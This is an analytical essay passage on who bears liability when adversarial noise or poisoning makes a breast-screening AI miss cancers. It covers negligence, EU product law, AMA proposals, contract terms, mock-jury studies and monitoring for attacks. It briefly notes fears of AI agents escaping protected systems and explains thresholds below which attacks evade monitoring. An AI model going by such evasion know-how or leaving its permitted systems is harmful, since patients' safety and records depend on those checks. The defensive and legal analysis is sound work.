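A woman's rights after a missed cancer do little for her unless someone is held responsible for the harm. Suppose an attacker alters her mammogram, the model clears it, and her cancer grows for a year before anyone finds it. The attacker is to blame, but the police may never identify them, and an attacker such as a disgruntled technician probably couldn't afford to compensate her. She will therefore seek compensation from the manufacturer, the hospital and the radiologist, none of whom intended to harm her.

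### Why blame is hard to place

On most accounts of moral responsibility, a person is to blame for a harm only if they had some control over it and knew, or ought to have known, that it might happen. A surgeon who operates on the wrong knee alone meets both conditions. When someone fools a diagnostic model, several parties each meet the conditions only in part. The manufacturer knows how the model fails but can't secure the hospital's image archive. The hospital can secure the archive but may not know how little noise can hide a cancer. The radiologist makes the final decision, sometimes from an image that shows nothing wrong.

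The attacker's guilt doesn't excuse anyone else. If a pharmacist leaves the morphine cupboard open and a thief uses the morphine to poison someone, the thief is fully to blame for the poisoning, and the pharmacist is still to blame for leaving the cupboard open. Who should pay is a separate question. A society may decide that a company should pay for harm its products cause even when the company was careful, because it profits from them and can insure against the cost.

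### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict what the machine will do. But a neural network's behaviour comes from its training examples, not from rules a programmer wrote, and nobody can tell from its internal settings how it will respond to every input. If responsibility requires prediction and control, nobody is responsible for some of the harm. Matthias didn't expect society to give these machines up, so he thought it would have to deal with the gap.

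Adversarial inputs seem to fit this argument well, since no manufacturer can list every pattern of noise that would fool its model. In *Artificial intelligence in hospitals*, Gaddas, Ben Dhiab and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about legal liability, which usually depends on what a person could foresee. They think many AI systems behave too unpredictably for that. Part of their worry, like part of Matthias's, is about systems that keep learning in use. The invented hospital's model does not keep learning, so the manufacturer can at least test the exact version that will read the mammograms.

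The usual reply is that to be responsible for harm, a person only has to foresee the kind of harm, not its details. A zookeeper who leaves the tiger's cage open can't predict whom the tiger will bite, but is responsible for the bite. Any manufacturer of diagnostic models now has good reason to expect that some pattern of noise will fool them. Selling the model anyway may be the right choice, but others can still ask the manufacturer to defend that choice. The ethicist Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), adds that even when nobody clearly deserves blame, people can hold each other responsible in other ways, such as demanding an explanation or insisting on better conduct in future.

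These replies make the gap much smaller, but I don't think they close it.

If a manufacturer tests as thoroughly as anyone knows how and publishes the results, but an attacker still succeeds with a new method, the manufacturer can be blamed only for selling the product, which probably saves lives. Making the AI itself liable wouldn't help, because it owns nothing and can't compensate anyone. Gaddas and colleagues report that the European Parliament rejected legal personality for AI in 2020, partly because it might dilute human accountability.

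### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite mistake, blaming someone who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators thought a valve was closed, but the light they relied on showed only that it had received a signal to close.

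A hospital puts a radiologist in the same position if it leaves only enough time to agree with the model. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, warn that the doctor may then take blame that partly belongs to the hospital, which designed the workflow. They call such a doctor a "liability sponge", another phrase they borrow from Elish and Tim Hwang.

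Elish drew her argument from a few famous accidents, which show that people sometimes misplace blame but not how often. People can also use the label to excuse someone who deserves criticism. A radiologist with enough time, a good image and a clear warning of tampering has real control, even as the last person in the chain. A fair test is whether a careful radiologist, given the same time and information, would probably have caught the error. If not, the hospital should look for the fault elsewhere.

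### When the clinician is negligent

To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused her harm. For a radiologist, the standard is what a reasonably competent colleague would have done, and courts usually rely on expert witnesses to establish it. If an attacker only added noise, the experts can judge from the mammogram whether a competent radiologist would have seen the cancer. If the attacker erased the cancer before the radiologist saw the scan, the radiologist could not have seen it, and the claim should fail.

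A doctor who misses an obvious cancer cannot use the model's agreement as a defence. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, says that in most US states the health care provider is liable when something goes wrong, whether or not AI was used. This gives doctors an incentive to avoid legal risk. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* describes an argument that the legally safest way to use medical AI is to confirm what the doctor already planned to do. A doctor who does that gains little from a model that is better than the doctor, because the model is most useful when the two disagree.

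That incentive could reverse. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care may come to include AI, in which case a radiologist might have to justify ignoring a model's flag. An attack that causes false alarms would then put radiologists under legal pressure to recall healthy women.

A federal nondiscrimination rule also exposes American doctors to possible penalties if they rely on algorithms that cause discriminatory harm, according to the AMA's *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*. A poisoned model that misses more disease in one sex could cause such harm, and a doctor who sees one patient at a time would have little chance of noticing.

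### When the hospital is negligent

A hospital may have to pay for its employees' negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong. This doesn't always help a patient in the United States, where many radiologists are independent contractors rather than employees. The hospital can also be negligent itself, for example if it leaves its archive unsecured, skips basic checks of the model or gives radiologists too little time. Gaddas and colleagues describe institutions' duties to validate and maintain AI systems and to train the staff who use them.

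The patient still has to prove causation, usually by showing that the hospital's failure more likely than not made the difference. Suppose the hospital showed radiologists the model's output before they had read the scan. In the small NHS reading study, readers found 39% of the cancers the model had missed when they could see its output, and 71% when they couldn't. At those rates, readers would miss 61 of 100 such cancers with the output on screen, and would have found at least 32 of those 61 without it. That is 52%, just over the 50% the patient has to exceed. The study included only 14 such cancers, so a defence lawyer could challenge the figure.

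### Harms that no patient can prove

The same rule treats the two groups of women affected by hardening very differently. In the invented example, the original model finds 10 of every 100 cancers under attack and the hardened model finds 70. Of the 90 that the original misses, the hardened model would have flagged at least 60, or 67%. A woman whose cancer the original model missed under attack could therefore show that the hardened model would probably have flagged it.

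Now suppose the hospital buys the hardened model and nobody attacks it. The model misses 13 of every 100 cancers and, as in the earlier example, the original would have found four of those 13. The choice of model certainly harmed some of the women whose cancers were missed, but each can show only a 31% chance that the original would have found hers, so none can prove that the choice harmed her.

Fear of lawsuits could therefore push a hospital towards a hardened model even when hardening causes more missed cancers overall. The pressure is weaker where courts compensate patients for a lost chance of a better outcome, as they do in some American states. A woman whose scan was attacked would also have to show that choosing the original model was unreasonable, not just that the hardened model would have helped her. A hospital can defend its choice well if it has written down its break-even calculation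 and its reasons.

### Suing the manufacturer in the United States

American product law lets an injured patient claim that a product had a defective design or inadequate warnings. Courts have not settled whether software on its own counts as a product. In a report by Medical Brief, the legal scholar Glenn Cohen says a patient may also struggle to learn how the model works, propose a reasonable alternative design, or prove that the model caused the bad outcome. The companies involved may also blame each other.

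Identifying a suitable alternative design is a particular problem for the patient. The patient might point to the hardened version, but the manufacturer could reply that this version misses more cancers in ordinary use. A fingerprint check is a better candidate because it barely reduces accuracy. The patient might have a stronger claim about warnings if the manufacturer advertised that the model withstood 300 attacks without mentioning that they all used a weak one-step method. A manufacturer of medical products can usually meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor instead of the patient, but a misleading statement to either would not meet that duty.

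A contract can affect such a claim. In a 2023 Alabama Supreme Court case about a death and a screening tool for heart abnormalities (SC-2022-0847), the developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors, according to Bettelheim (2026) in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. The ruling binds courts only in Alabama and didn't involve an attack, but it gives every manufacturer a reason to put the same words in its licence.

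Those words are fair if doctors actually decide. At the invented hospital, a radiologist reads each mammogram before seeing the model's output, so the licence would be accurate. If the hospital let the model clear women without a radiologist, or gave radiologists three seconds per scan, the same sentence would be false, and a court should look at how the manufacturer expected hospitals to use the model. Martin Hilbert, a professor who studies the social role of algorithms, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are increasingly holding the companies that design, train and deploy AI responsible for what it does. The Alabama case may therefore be a poor guide to later ones.

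### When a criminal is part of the cause

Each defendant will also argue that the attacker caused the harm. Under American common law, a deliberate crime can be a superseding cause, which means that whoever made an earlier mistake isn't liable for the injury. If a hospital carelessly gives a woman the wrong appointment time and a mugger attacks her on the way home, the hospital isn't liable for the mugging.

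The argument fails when the risk of crime is the reason for the precaution. Hospitals restrict access to their archives to prevent tampering, so a hospital that leaves its archive open can't escape liability by pointing out that someone tampered with it. The same applies to a manufacturer that sells a model as resistant to attack. The radiologist's duty to look for cancer doesn't depend on why the model was wrong.

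A defendant can no longer reasonably cite the lack of confirmed cases to argue that nobody could have expected an attack. That argument would have been reasonable in 2015, but since then Finlayson and colleagues have described the motives for attacks in *Science*, the FDA has listed evasion and poisoning among the threats to AI devices, and the EU has named both in legislation. A hospital can still argue that the risk was too small to justify an expensive defence.

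### The EU's new product liability rules

A patient in the EU will have an easier claim against the manufacturer under Directive 2024/2853, which covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to older products. Liability is strict, so the patient must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

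The directive expressly makes software a product, whether it runs on the hospital's computers or in the cloud. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. A security weakness can therefore be a defect even if the model makes no errors on ordinary scans. But a product isn't defective merely because a better one is on the market, such as a hardened version of the same model.

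Manufacturers also remain responsible for safety while they control the software. They can't avoid liability by arguing that a weakness appeared after sale if they failed to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then makes it available or puts it into service, takes on the manufacturer's liability. This rule might apply to a hospital that retrained the model on its own mammograms.

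The rules on evidence deal with several of the obstacles that Cohen describes. Once a patient has presented a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its attack tests, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
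- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.

If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court will presume it. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient if the product was defective. The directive's preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a security weakness. The manufacturer also can't exclude this liability by contract, so a licence like the one in Alabama wouldn't protect a manufacturer whose model was defective, though it might still be evidence of how the manufacturer meant doctors to use the model.

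The directive doesn't cover a hospital's careless security or a radiologist's careless reading, so patients still depend on national law for those claims. The EU planned to make them easier too, through an AI Liability Directive, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Gaddas and colleagues describe it as one of two major instruments the EU has introduced, although it was only a proposal.

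### What doctors, hospitals and manufacturers want

In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems. The AMA argues that doctors shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when much of the technology is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). According to Tanner, the AMA's general principle is that whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm should be accountable.

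Bettelheim reports that the AMA went further in November, calling for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be held responsible for harmful errors. This extends earlier AMA principles that, according to Nashville Medical News' *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice*, placed liability on whoever mandates the use of AI and on the developers of systems that act autonomously.

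The principle of the best-placed party is a good one because it puts the cost of harm on those who can reduce it. The proposed shield is less convincing, because a radiologist who accepts a false all-clear on an obvious cancer is also well placed to prevent harm, and legal protection would weaken one reason to look carefully. Much would also depend on the words "as intended". If the manufacturer's instructions require an independent reading of every scan, it could describe almost any missed cancer as misuse, and radiologists would lose the protection. Views also differ within the profession. A speaker on an AMA panel said doctors should understand that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", according to Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*.

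The dispute between hospitals and device makers over who should monitor the models also affects injured patients. Bettelheim reports that hospitals say opaque models make flaws hard to find. That is a strong argument when the weakness is inside the model, but it does little to excuse an unsecured archive. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring duties that ignore a product's risk, but lighter monitoring would leave patients with less evidence for a claim.

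Some manufacturers accept liability. Digital Diagnostics, which makes an autonomous system for detecting diabetic eye disease, welcomed the AMA's view that developers of such systems should accept it. This makes sense for products that issue results without a doctor, since a clinic would be unlikely to buy one if it had to answer for decisions none of its staff made.

The dispute is sharpest over AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision. Anderson told Tanner that many health systems and leading AI companies are in a "standoff" over who will control the agents and take responsibility for them. Hospitals fear, for instance, that an agent might leave their protected systems and expose patients' records. Anderson sees a possible compromise in Utah. The state was considering shared liability, and the company Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance while it tests AI-assisted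 prescription renewals there. A mammogram classifier is much simpler than an agent, but the invented hospital can ask the classifier's manufacturer for insurance too.

### What to negotiate in the contract

An indemnification clause is a promise to cover another party's losses, often including legal costs. The manufacturer may promise to cover the hospital if the model is defective, or the hospital may promise to cover the manufacturer if a patient sues. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the AMA's October framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses. KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026) argues that AI companies damage clinicians' trust when their terms place all the risk of the model's mistakes on the clinician's licence. It calls for clear performance claims, a defined intended use and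 real indemnification.

A liability cap can make a manufacturer's promise to cover a hospital's losses worth very little. Suppose a manufacturer agrees to cover all losses from defects but caps its liability at one year's fees, which in this invented example are $50,000. If a missed cancer leads to a $1 million settlement for which the hospital is legally responsible, the manufacturer pays $50,000 and the hospital pays the remaining $950,000. If the manufacturer goes bankrupt, the promise is worth nothing unless the manufacturer has insurance that covers the claim.

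The hypothetical hospital should try to obtain these terms:

- The manufacturer pays for harm caused by defects in the model, by false statements about its robustness, and by successful attacks within the limit it advertised. The hospital pays for harm caused by its own poor security or by using the model in ways the instructions forbid.
- The cap reflects the likely size of an injury claim, not the price of the software.
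- The manufacturer carries insurance that covers bodily injury from a cyberattack, and sends proof every year. Some cyber policies cover lost data but not injured patients.
- The indemnity protects individual clinicians as well as the hospital.
- The manufacturer keeps each version of the model and its attack-test reports for as long as patients can sue, and hands over what is needed to investigate a claim.
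- Any sentence that leaves the final decision to the clinician matches the way the hospital will actually use the model.

A small hospital may have no power to change a standard contract, but it can buy through a regional group or choose another supplier. If it can't get any of these terms, it should at least ask its insurer, before it scans the first patient, whether its policy covers harm from a manipulated AI system. None of these arrangements should delay the patient's compensation. The hospital and the manufacturer can dispute their shares afterwards.

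### One missed cancer and four possible causes

Suppose the invented hospital buys the hardened model. A radiologist reads a woman's mammogram first and misses a faint cancer, as competent radiologists sometimes do. An insider has added noise to the scan, so the model clears her, though it would have flagged the original. A year later she needs more aggressive treatment than she would have needed at the time of the mammogram. The table shows who, apart from the attacker, would probably be held responsible under each approach.

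| What went wrong | Negligence | EU product liability | AMA's best-placed party |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer never tried adaptive attacks | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, if the weakness was a defect | Manufacturer |
| The hospital left its image archive open | Hospital | Manufacturer, but only if the model was also defective | Hospital |
| The radiologist ignored a tampering warning | Radiologist, and often the employer | Manufacturer, but only if the model or the warning was defective | Radiologist, unless the hospital made the warning useless |
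| Everyone met the standard and the attack was new | Nobody | Possibly the manufacturer | Unclear |

If the manufacturer never tried adaptive attacks, the patient must show that testing with them would have made a difference. It might have led the manufacturer to fix the weakness, or to disclose it so that the hospital protected its images better. The manufacturer may say that its competitors don't run adaptive attacks either. An American court rejected a similar excuse in the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, which concerned tugboats that went to sea without working radios and lost their cargo in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court held that an entire industry can be careless. AI agents can now break some defences unaided, so a manufacturer can hardly claim that a first adaptive test is too expensive.

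If the hospital left its image archive unsecured, it is the obvious defendant. The manufacturer may share liability if the adversarial noise was within the limit it had advertised, because customers were entitled to expect the model to resist it. A court would have less reason to call the model defective if the manufacturer had advertised no protection and had clearly told hospitals to secure their images.

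When a radiologist ignores a warning, who is to blame depends on how often the warning has been false. Suppose a scan fails the fingerprint check, and the radiologist closes the message saying it may have been altered. That was careless if the check had failed only twice in the past year. But if the check fails by mistake on 2% of scans, the radiologists see about 200 warnings a year, probably all false, and will soon learn to close them. The hospital knew or should have known this, so it deserves most of the blame. Blaming only the radiologist would be a clear case of Elish's crumple zone.

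If everyone met the standard and the attack was new, the woman gets nothing under negligence law. The EU directive might help her, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. But unless national law rules out this defence, the manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. That should be hard to show, because the general weakness was well known even though the particular attack was new. The manufacturer's better argument is that one successful attack doesn't prove the product was defective, because no reasonable person expects it to resist every attack.

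A compensation fund would deal with this case more reliably. The United States compensates people for certain vaccine injuries without requiring them to prove negligence, and pays for it with a tax on each dose. If new attacks hid one cancer in every million mammograms, and a fund paid $1 million for each, the levy would be $1 per mammogram. Nobody knows the true rate, so the initial levy would have to be a guess. The fund should also be able to recover its money from a careless manufacturer or hospital, because otherwise manufacturers and hospitals would have less reason to prevent attacks.

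### Whether passing a robustness test should be a defence

Manufacturers would like passing a test to protect them from lawsuits, and this protection would have some advantages. A company that can't reduce its legal risk by testing has less reason to pay for tests, and may prefer not to discover weaknesses that a patient's lawyer could later find in its files. With a clear pass mark, small manufacturers would also know what they have to do.

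If passing the test were a complete defence, manufacturers would train their models only to pass it, even if an adaptive attack could still easily fool the models. Manufacturers would also stay protected after the test result was out of date, since a model that passed in 2026 might be easy to fool two years later.

In American law, how much official approval protects a manufacturer depends on the type of review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred many state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's most demanding review. Most AI devices take easier routes to market, where that protection generally doesn't apply. Complying with a safety rule is then usually evidence of good design, but not proof. Under the EU directive, breaking a mandatory safety rule can create a presumption of defect, but following the rule creates no presumption of safety.

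A passed test should count as evidence that the manufacturer was careful, but how much should depend on the test. Independent adaptive attacks on the version the hospital uses should count for a lot, and 300 runs of a one-step attack for almost nothing. The test matters less in a strict liability claim, where the question is whether the product was safe enough, not how hard the manufacturer tried. If an attack succeeded within the advertised limit, the woman has good evidence that the model didn't do what the manufacturer said it would. If the attack was larger than the limit, the test is not evidence about it either way, but a manufacturer that stated the limit plainly has at least given the hospital fair warning.

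The hospital has a stronger claim to rely on the result, since it usually can't repeat the manufacturer's tests. That excuses it for missing hidden weaknesses in the model, but not for leaving an archive open or for continuing to rely on the result after learning that someone has broken the defence.

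## How jurors and the public assign blame

In American malpractice trials, juries usually decide whether a radiologist was careless, though few jurors have experience reading scans. Most claims settle before a verdict, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, but lawyers base settlements partly on what they expect a jury to decide. Researchers have therefore presented ordinary people with hypothetical lawsuits and asked whom they blame. The answers also matter to patients who never sue, because a radiologist who expects to be blamed for overruling a model has a reason to defer to it.

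### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

In 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published an experiment with 1,334 US adults in the journal NEJM AI. Each participant read a short description of a lawsuit against a radiologist. For 652 of them, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and for the other 682, a lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what the description said about AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Anyone who answered no counted as siding with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results:

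| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears contain disease | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A correct AI flag hurt the radiologist's defence in both cases. When the AI also missed the disease, the radiologist fared about the same as with no AI. The six-point difference in the bleed case could easily be due to chance.

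Telling participants about the AI's errors made a large difference in the bleed case. In the cancer case, which is closer to breast screening, it changed the results by only six or seven points, which could be due to chance with about 136 people in each group.

Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right. Jurors may also have a more sensible reason to blame a radiologist who missed a bleed that a program found, since the bleed was presumably visible. But that inference can fail because neural networks partly rely on fine detail that radiologists don't use, so a program's flag doesn't establish that a competent radiologist would have detected the disease.

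### Reading the scan before the AI's output

The same group then tested whether the radiologist's workflow changes the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, later published in Nature Health (March 2026), 282 participants read about the missed brain bleed. The AI had correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that made the bleed dangerous and suffered permanent brain damage.

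When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's output, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had first read it without the AI and then with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. The difference is 22 points, with a margin of error of about 11. The 52.9% is close to the 56.3% in the earlier experiment's version without AI, so the extra reading may remove most of the penalty for overruling a correct flag.

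This result is slightly odd because the radiologist who read the scan twice missed the bleed both times. The radiologist overruled the AI in both versions, so the result can't be explained by Carey's suggestion, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, that jurors were punishing doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp the AI. Jurors may have valued the independent opinion, or just the extra effort. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed the number of readings and their order at the same time.

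It also leaves out the case where the AI misses the abnormality too, which matters most for an attack that hides disease. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a first reading reduces blame in that case.

### Following advice that turns out badly

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) studied treatment instead of diagnosis in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They repeated a US experiment from Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) and added participants from Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

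In the story, an AI system recommends either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. Her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and in every version the treatment harms her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Participants | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Accepted nonstandard advice | Rejected nonstandard advice |
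|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US laypeople | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| 248 German doctors | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |
| 1,358 German laypeople | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |

All three groups judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. For nonstandard advice, the researchers conclude that participants judged doctors the same whether they accepted or rejected it. That is convincing for the laypeople but less so for the German doctors, whose results are consistent with an advantage of up to 0.67 points for accepting, close to the 0.72-point gap for standard advice.

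The malpractice insurer Richard Anderson sees more danger in following AI advice. He told Medical Economics (2026) that a doctor who departs from standard care on an AI's advice and harms the patient has by definition violated that standard. Anderson was describing the legal rule, while the participants were judging what seemed reasonable, so both may be right. A doctor who follows AI advice can still lose a lawsuit, but these ratings give little sign that jurors would be harsher because the advice came from a machine.

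### Blaming the doctor and blaming the hospital

The public mostly blames doctors for errors made with AI. In *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), a US survey, 66.0% of the public and 57.3% of physicians said the physician should be responsible for such an error. Only 32.9% of the public said the same of the company that supplied the AI, compared with 43.8% of physicians.

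Christopher Myers and two co-authors argued in JAMA Health Forum in 2025 that this puts an "almost superhuman" burden on doctors. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), they think doctors risk both following wrong advice and ignoring correct advice, often without any way to tell which they are doing. The article presents an argument, not an experiment, but the surveys and mock trials support its claim that people blame the doctor first.

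Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran two studies of how people react when a hospital's care injures a patient. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare’s AI problem isn’t technology, it’s trust* reports that participants held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to take legal action, when AI was involved than when only a human doctor was.

The second study compared three ways of working: the AI did the main task with little oversight, a doctor reviewed the AI's output, or a doctor combined the AI's output with an independent assessment. Participants blamed the hospital significantly less, and were less likely to complain, when the doctor made an independent assessment. This fits the mock jury result, since people in both experiments were more forgiving when the doctor had formed their own opinion.

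The Cambridge researchers suggest that hospitals present AI as part of a collaboration with doctors, but hospitals should do so only if it is true. A hospital that gives radiologists a few seconds per scan could call the process collaborative and receive less blame without making any patient safer.

### How blame encourages deference

If jurors punish radiologists for overruling a correct AI flag, the safest legal course for radiologists is to act on every flag. Baird told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this causes patients anxiety and leads to unnecessary tests. An attack that causes false alarms would exploit this incentive.

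The jury figures alone would justify only a small change in behaviour. Suppose a radiologist dismisses a flag when the chance of disease seems below 1%. The share of jurors siding with the patient was 72.9% instead of 56.3%. If that share is a fair guide to the chance of losing a case, the radiologist could keep the same legal risk by lowering the threshold to about 0.8%. Fear may change behaviour more than this calculation suggests. The chief medical officer of the radiology company vRad told Carey that an average radiologist faces at least one claim every seven years, and that even a claim the radiologist wins can be miserable.

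The legal incentive to agree with the AI is weaker when an attack hides cancer. A radiologist who suspects cancer and overrules an all-clear risks an unnecessary recall, which is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed cancer. Radiologists who accept a false all-clear are therefore probably influenced more by automation bias than by fear of juries. The exception is when jurors hear that the AI rarely clears a scan with disease. In the bleed case, only 34.0% of jurors told this sided with the patient, so agreeing with the AI protected the radiologist.

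Hospital rules can make deferring to AI more attractive than juries do. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* describes a policy at a hospital in Shenzhen that makes clinicians liable for any harm caused by overriding a correct AI recommendation. If the AI and the clinician are both wrong, the hospital, the developer and independent experts review how to share liability. The policy also sensibly makes clinicians liable if they skip a required verification step. But it gives an unsure clinician a reason to follow the AI, because liability can be shared if both are wrong.

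### Whether responsibility makes doctors more careful

A randomised experiment from July 2026 offers little support for the argument that doctors who expect blame will check more carefully. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu asked 96 Chinese physicians to diagnose ten written cases, first alone and then with advice from ChatGPT. Those who had read that they bore full responsibility were right 59.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% for a control group.

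Physicians who had read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers scored 49.6%, though this drop could be due to chance. Those who saw reminders of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI scored highest, at 71.7%. Each group had only 24 physicians, and the reminder group's true advantage over the control group could plausibly be between 4 and 21 points.

A hospital should test such reminders before relying on them to protect against attacks. The physicians who saw them agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than the control group. That may help when the advice is usually good, but it could do harm when an attack has made the advice wrong. The reminders also appear only after the physician and the model disagree, so they can't help a radiologist who has missed the same cancer as the model.

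### What the experiments leave out

None of these studies involves a model that someone fooled on purpose. Jurors who learned of an attack might blame the attacker and excuse the radiologist. They might also decide that the radiologist was there to catch such errors, or blame the hospital for leaving its images unprotected. The mock jurors could not blame the hospital because the researchers asked only about the radiologist.

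An experiment could use the invented breast-screening case to test how people assign blame. Every participant would read that the model and the radiologist had both missed a cancer. Some would learn that the model had made an ordinary error, others that an insider had added faint noise to the image, and others that the insider had erased the cancer from the image the radiologist saw. Participants would then divide the blame among the manufacturer, the hospital, the radiologist and the attacker. If they blamed the radiologist equally for the noise and for the erased cancer, lawyers in a real trial would need to explain the difference carefully.

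The participants also read short texts, whereas a real jury hears days of evidence and argument from opposing experts. They answered individually instead of deliberating, so 74.7% is not the patient's chance of winning. If juries of twelve were drawn at random from such people, about 94% would begin with a majority for the patient after a single reading, and about 47% after two. If discussion then tended to favour the initial majority, the first reading would make even more difference than the individual answers suggest. But jurors can also persuade each other out of a first impression, and nobody tested which would happen here.

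### Making it safer to disagree

An independent first reading is the best-supported remedy, mainly because it helps patients. Mock jurors also blame radiologists less when they read the scan this way, which gives radiologists another reason to welcome it. vRad goes further and runs its AI only after the radiologist has signed the report. If the AI's result and the report differ, a second radiologist reviews the scan and can send it back to the original reader, who makes the final decision.

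If the software locks and timestamps a radiologist's reading before the model's result appears, the radiologist can prove in court that the reading took place. The record could also discourage radiologists from deferring to the model, because one who noted a suspicious mass and dropped it after the model's all-clear would have to explain that note in court.

Disclosing error rates is riskier, because it can protect radiologists who wrongly agree with the AI as well as those who wrongly overrule it. The false omission rate, the share of cleared scans that contain disease, is especially misleading in screening. At the invented hospital, the original model clears about 9,000 of 10,000 women, including 6 with cancer, so the rate is under 0.1%. If an attack made it miss 54 of the 60 cancers, the rate would still be 0.6%, the same as for a program that cleared every woman.

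Jurors should instead hear how many of every 100 cancers the model misses, both on ordinary scans and under attack. If the radiologist overruled a flag, jurors should also hear that about 95% of this model's flags are false alarms. Nobody has tested how jurors respond to these figures, and the cancer results above suggest the effect may be modest.

Legislators could also protect reasoned disagreement by providing that overruling an AI system is not, by itself, evidence of negligence if the doctor read the scan independently and recorded a clinical reason. The patient could still call experts to testify that any competent radiologist would have seen the cancer. Without that safeguard, the rule would be unfair to patients, because a doctor could ignore an obvious tumour and write "appears benign" in the record.

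The American Medical Association's proposed liability shield would mostly help doctors who followed the AI's advice. A doctor who overruled the AI and was wrong might get no protection, so the shield could give doctors even more reason to defer to the AI.

A hospital doesn't need a new law to promise in writing that it won't discipline a radiologist for a documented, reasonable decision to overrule the model, even if the model turns out to be right. The promise wouldn't bind a jury, but most disagreements never reach one, and a radiologist deciding whether to trust their own reading may worry more about a manager than about a trial.

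## Detecting, handling and reporting a suspected attack

A radiologist who overrules the model may be the first to notice an attack, but a single disagreement is weak evidence of one. At the hypothetical hospital, which kept the original model, radiologists will overrule it nearly 1,000 times a year for ordinary reasons. Staff need ways to notice an unusual change and then work out whether drift, a technical fault or a person caused it.

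### Warning signs

The number of women the model flags is the easiest figure to monitor, but it reveals only large attacks. The original model flags about 87 women a month, and chance alone can move that figure between about 70 and 105. If an attacker altered the scans of all five women who had cancer in a given month, the model would flag about four fewer women and nobody would notice. An attack that made every scan look healthy would stand out quickly, because the hospital screens about 40 women on a working day and, without an attack, the chance that the model flags none of them two days running is about 1 in 7,000.

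Disagreements are more informative if the hospital counts only confirmed cancers that a radiologist found and the model cleared. At the rates in the NHS reading study, a normal year would have about four such cases. Three in one month would occur by chance about once in 15 years, but if someone used noise to hide all five cancers in a month, radiologists would probably find three or four. Biopsy results can take weeks, however, which would delay detection.

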